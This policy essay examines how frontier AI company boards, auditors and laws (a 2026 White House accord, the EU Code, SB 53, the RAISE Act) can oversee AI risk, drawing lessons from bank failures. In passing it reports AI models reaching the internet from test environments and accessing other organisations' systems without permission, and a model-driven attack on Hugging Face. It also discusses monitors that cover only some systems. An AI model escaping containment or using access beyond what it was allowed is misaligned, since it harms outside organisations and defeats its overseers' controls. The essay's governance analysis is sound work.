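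SVB also changed a model when it produced unwelcome results. Its measure of interest-rate risk had exceeded the bank's limits, and in April 2022 managers began assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. This made the risk look smaller without reducing it, much as JPMorgan's new VaR model had done ten years earlier. An experienced director would probably have asked what evidence supported the new assumption. Customers later withdrew their money faster than almost anyone had imagined.

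SVB's failure is not enough to conclude that the rule doesn't work, because one of the rule's main requirements was not in operation at SVB for most of 2022, and reviews of failed banks don't cover failures that a good risk committee prevented. The case shows that a regulator can require a post more easily than it can ensure that someone competent fills it. Access also mattered less than at JPMorgan, because SVB's published accounts disclosed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on its bonds. Any director could read that figure, but someone had to recognise that the bank might be forced to sell the bonds.

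### Three studies of boards and risk

Individual failures can't show what usually happens, so economists have compared many companies.

A change in American rules after 2002 required companies whose audit committees included insiders to bring in outside directors, while other companies already complied. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas compared how the two groups' boards and performance changed between 2000 and 2005. They measured how hard it was to learn about a company by how many financial analysts followed it, how much those analysts disagreed and how wrong their forecasts were. Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at those that were hard to learn about.

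*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored more than 70 of the largest American bank groups on the strength of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the risk committee's banking experience and how often the committee met. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans and smaller losses on their shares' worst days.

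In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had caused this by choosing experts who would approve anything. They think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time.

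The two banking studies are compatible, because a risk officer is paid to limit losses and an independent director is meant to serve shareholders. Neither study proves cause and effect. A bank may give its risk officer high status because it is already cautious, in which case copying the arrangement would not make a reckless bank safer. Similarly, a bank that plans to buy complicated securities may recruit directors who understand them. Researchers can adjust for a bank's size and other measurable traits, but they cannot directly observe its appetite for risk. Both studies also rely heavily on a single crisis.

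Duchin and colleagues' study has a stronger design, since a rule change forced companies to act. But it measured financial performance, and a board that delays a dangerous product may well reduce profits. Analysts' forecasts are also a rough guide to what directors can learn from inside a company. The study's result fits the idea that outsiders need good access, but it doesn't show that giving them access would make a company safer.

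Minton and colleagues' finding is the most relevant to anyone choosing directors for an AI company. A machine learning expert will understand a risk report better than a banker, but may also be more excited by what the model can do or more confident that engineers can fix its faults. Technical expertise helps directors judge a risk accurately, but how much risk they accept depends on whose interests they serve and who would bear the losses.

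## Board committees and auditors under the White House accord and recent laws

No American law requires a frontier AI company's board to have a risk committee like the one a large bank must have. In September 2026, six companies voluntarily promised something similar in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The European Union, California and New York have also adopted rules on who checks an AI company and what it must reveal. The accord and these rules would all give overseers some information, but none requires any director to understand AI.

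### Four layers of control

President Trump and six executives signed the two-page accord on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must set up "four layers of controls and audits":

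1. Technical controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
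4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people who run the controls and the auditors, receives their reports, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The wording on hacking came after several incidents. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Because the first layer covers training, it should apply to models that a company never releases, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

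Under the fourth layer, the board committee would hear from the auditors as well as from staff. The committee has to "ensure" that the company fixes problems, but it is unclear how it could do so, because the accord does not give it the power to stop a training run or a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under a separate agreement, but directors at most of the other signatories would have to rely on their general authority over the chief executive.

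The promises are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce them. The companies wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, and Zuckerberg told reporters, "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

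A company that falsely told customers or investors that an independent auditor had checked its controls might break consumer protection or securities law, even if its promise to have the audit was voluntary. If it openly abandoned the promise, it would probably face only embarrassment.

### Deadlines for December and January

The accord set no dates, but officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates from a White House statement. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, appears in xAI's place.

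| Date | What each company should do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

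Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord "nonbinding". The deadlines therefore add pressure but no legal duty, and the last item is only an aim.

Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to check, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A committee that meets in late January may therefore have only management's account to review. But from 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, which was not possible before.

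The accord leaves the auditor's role almost entirely open. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then judge them. A company could also agree with its auditor on a narrow scope that leaves out its biggest risks, and customers might mistake a clean report for a broad endorsement. Desai is right that the accord leaves these questions open, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

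The accord also does not specify what auditors may see or how their reports reach the committee. Management might receive a draft first and negotiate changes, or pass on a summary. The accord does not promise auditors a right to meet the directors alone.

It isn't clear which committees will count. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had no AI researcher in October, and the accord would not require the company to add one. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board, so independent directors on a committee would owe their seats to the chief executive they are supposed to check.

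### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

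The safety chapter is much more specific than the accord about boards. A large company can meet the Code's oversight requirement by giving the job to "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function", which for an American company means a board committee. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. An internal audit function should check the work and report to the board or another independent body.

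The Code also requires a company's leadership to oversee whether the people responsible for managing risk have enough staff, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". A board committee could cite those words when it asks for logs or an engineer's time. But they do not give the committee a right to inspect anything, because the company still decides how much access is appropriate.

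The Code sets no expertise requirement for directors, but it requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test a model for each of the severe risks the Code covers. These evaluators need "significant domain expertise" in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and good information security. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

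Testing teams should have adequate access to the model, which can include its internal signals and versions with few safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so following this suggestion would be a real improvement.

These evaluators test models, but much of what goes wrong in a company has little to do with how a model answers questions. Checking whether a monitor covers every system would fall to internal audit or to outside assurance, which the Code expects only "as appropriate". The AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, so it may not cover a research model that a company never plans to sell.

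### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects.

One of those subjects is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the framework. Another is "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The law does not specify what the practices should be or what the third parties should know, so a company could apparently comply by accurately describing a weak arrangement. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

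SB 53 is stronger on internal deployment. A company must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it addresses the danger of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state could learn from these summaries about models the public has never heard of, but the law does not require a board committee to read them.

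The whistleblower rules bring employees' safety concerns to the board. Companies may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director does not go to that person.

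This gives directors a regular source of bad news that doesn't depend on what executives choose to raise. It might have helped at OpenAI, where staff had warned about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to a *New York Times* report that Duball relays. But the channel covers only some employees and only extreme dangers. An engineer who noticed an AI agent asking for a file on a message board in May would hardly have thought of catastrophe. Quarterly reports can also be too slow, since only two months passed between the first message and the break-in.

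The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examined SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report by 13 writers led by Scott Singer. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They think California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate and assess AI, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call the law a "critical first step" and expect it to produce evidence for better laws.

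That is a reasonable defence of a law that requires disclosure before it requires particular safeguards. But the state mostly receives summaries and incident reports that companies write themselves, so it has to take most of what they say on trust. It can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Company frameworks must cover largely the same subjects as in California, so New York also lets companies decide what qualifications directors and outside assessors need. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank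 and insurance regulator, will oversee developers. The amended act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower channel to directors.

| Text | Expertise required | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | None specified for directors or auditors | The board committee receives reports from staff and auditors; auditors' access is undefined |
| EU Code of Practice (optional way to meet the AI Act) | Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience in testing models; no test for directors | Adequate access and time for model tests; access to information for those responsible for risk |
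| SB 53 (law) | None specified | Summaries on internal use go to the state; staff reports go to directors each quarter |
| RAISE Act (law from January 2027) | None specified | Framework much like California's; incident reports go to the state within 72 hours |

None of the four texts requires a board committee to have both expertise and access, as the Federal Reserve's rule for large banks does.

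SB 53 could give the accord some legal force. The California law requires developers to comply with their own published frameworks and bars misleading statements about whether they have. If a company added the accord's promises to its framework, including those about the committee and the auditor, those promises would be enforceable for as long as they stayed in the document.

### What a serious audit would need

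The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are useful for interpreting the accord's third layer. A level 1 review, which relies heavily on the company's own statements, would probably satisfy the accord's wording, because an independent outsider would have assessed the controls. But under the accord, the reviewer is supposed to assess whether those controls operate as intended, which written answers and a few interviews can't establish. Level 2, in which reviewers also sample logs and records, seems to be the lowest level suited to that task. Finding a deliberately hidden failure would usually require level 3.

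Take the hypothetical monitor that reads only 60% of the systems on which AI agents run. A serious auditor would begin by getting a complete list of those systems and comparing it with another record, such as the company's use of computing power, in case the list itself had gaps. The auditor would then pick systems at random and check whether the monitor reads them. With ten systems, the chance that all of them happen to be monitored is

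0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

so the auditor would find the problem more than 99% of the time. If management supplied ten examples from the list of monitored systems, the auditor would never find it, however carefully they examined each one. The second audit could cost as much as the first and produce a longer report.

Next, the auditor would plant misconduct without warning the staff who run the monitor, and check whether it triggered an alert. It would also be worth checking how the person who received the alert responded, because the control depends on the response as well as the alert. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders understood what its agents were doing and still advised that the test could continue. Finally, the auditor would take a few serious incidents from the past year and check when, if ever, each one reached the board committee.

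Some of this work needs an AI researcher who can design misconduct that a capable model might plausibly attempt, but much of it needs the habits of an ordinary auditor, such as not accepting a list from the people under review. Desai also points out that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring skills the other lacks.

Level 2 work takes months, so an auditor hired on 31 December could not do it by the end of January. A company could still name the level it wants in the contract and show that contract to the committee. Anthropic has gone beyond the accord by giving METR staff access close to that of its own risk team, and Congress may require something similar. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make developers embed outside evaluators in their work. OpenAI supports the bill.

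Access alone would not make companies act on what testers find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants common ways of measuring risk, channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. The accord's board committee formally has that last duty, so a committee willing to carry it out could give an auditor some of the leverage Bogen thinks is missing.

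### Leaks, scarce auditors, fees and delay

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. An auditor with deep access learns how a company trains its models, and one who works for several companies is an attractive target for hackers. Reviewers can do much of the work on company premises and computers, and the EU Code requires evaluators to protect confidential information. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

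These precautions do more to keep secrets from the public than to prevent a break-in at an auditor. The objection applies most strongly to copying model weights or training methods, which an audit of monitoring rarely needs. It applies less to showing an auditor incident records or the list of monitored systems, although a list of *unmonitored* systems would help an attacker. Trade secrets are a bigger problem for Elon Musk's proposal, which Rubio-Licht also reports, that AI companies test one another's models before release.

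There may also be too few qualified people. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, and six companies with teams that size would need 36 people at once. The Carnegie report's list of contributors suggests how small the field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former Anthropic trustee, has since joined Anthropic's staff. Michael Chen now works for the California office that receives companies' reports, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. People who move between companies and overseers understand both, but these moves make it harder to find an auditor who has never worked for the company and doesn't hope to.

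The shortage is a good reason to start with the tasks that need the fewest specialists. Experienced auditors could learn fairly quickly to compare lists of systems, trace alerts and check incident records, while the few alignment researchers concentrated on whether the tests are valid. Desai cites a new service from the American accountants' institute and the firm AIUC that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The service shows that mixed teams are practical, though it was not designed for unreleased frontier models. The EU Code's exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator is sensible for now, but it could become an excuse if companies don't help pay to train more evaluators.

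Payment is harder to solve because an auditor who depends on a company's fees may hesitate to fail it, and a strict auditor can lose clients to a lenient one. An auditor makes the second point in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) and calls for rules so that careful firms aren't undercut.

Experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories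 cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about a model's motives.

METR relies on donations instead of fees, but donations are unlikely to fund deep audits at every frontier company for years. The companies could instead pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors. It would be simpler to let the independent committee hire, pay and dismiss the auditor. Audit committees of listed American companies have had to do this for their financial auditors since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The accord lets each company decide whether to give its committee these powers.

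The last objection is that if every model has to wait for an auditor, a careful company may lose customers to a less careful one. But auditors can do most of the work described here throughout the year without delaying a launch, because it concerns how a company runs its systems. Only tests of the finished model need time just before release. A delay of twenty working days matters in this industry, though it matters less if competitors wait as well. The accord covers six American companies and would not bind a Chinese developer, so it would be naive to expect the six to accept long delays. The objection is weaker for internal deployment, because a company can begin with a few users and tight permissions while the auditors work.

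### The industry's own standards body

Common rules for auditors could fill many of these gaps, and three of the companies want to write some. Rubio-Licht relays a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are proceeding without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

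FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry, so its example supports the idea that companies can fund their own overseer. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. But most brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. The AI companies' plan has no such supervisor, and no law would require a developer to join.

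Such a body could still do useful work quickly. It could define auditors' minimum qualifications, set the access that members must give them, and run the common fund that would separate auditors from the companies they review. The companies know better than any legislature what a good test looks like, and the accord already commits its signatories to meet regularly about standards. But they may agree to require only what the least willing member already does. The body's effectiveness depends largely on whether it can publish a failed review over a member's objection, and whether a company that leaves after failing a review must disclose that.
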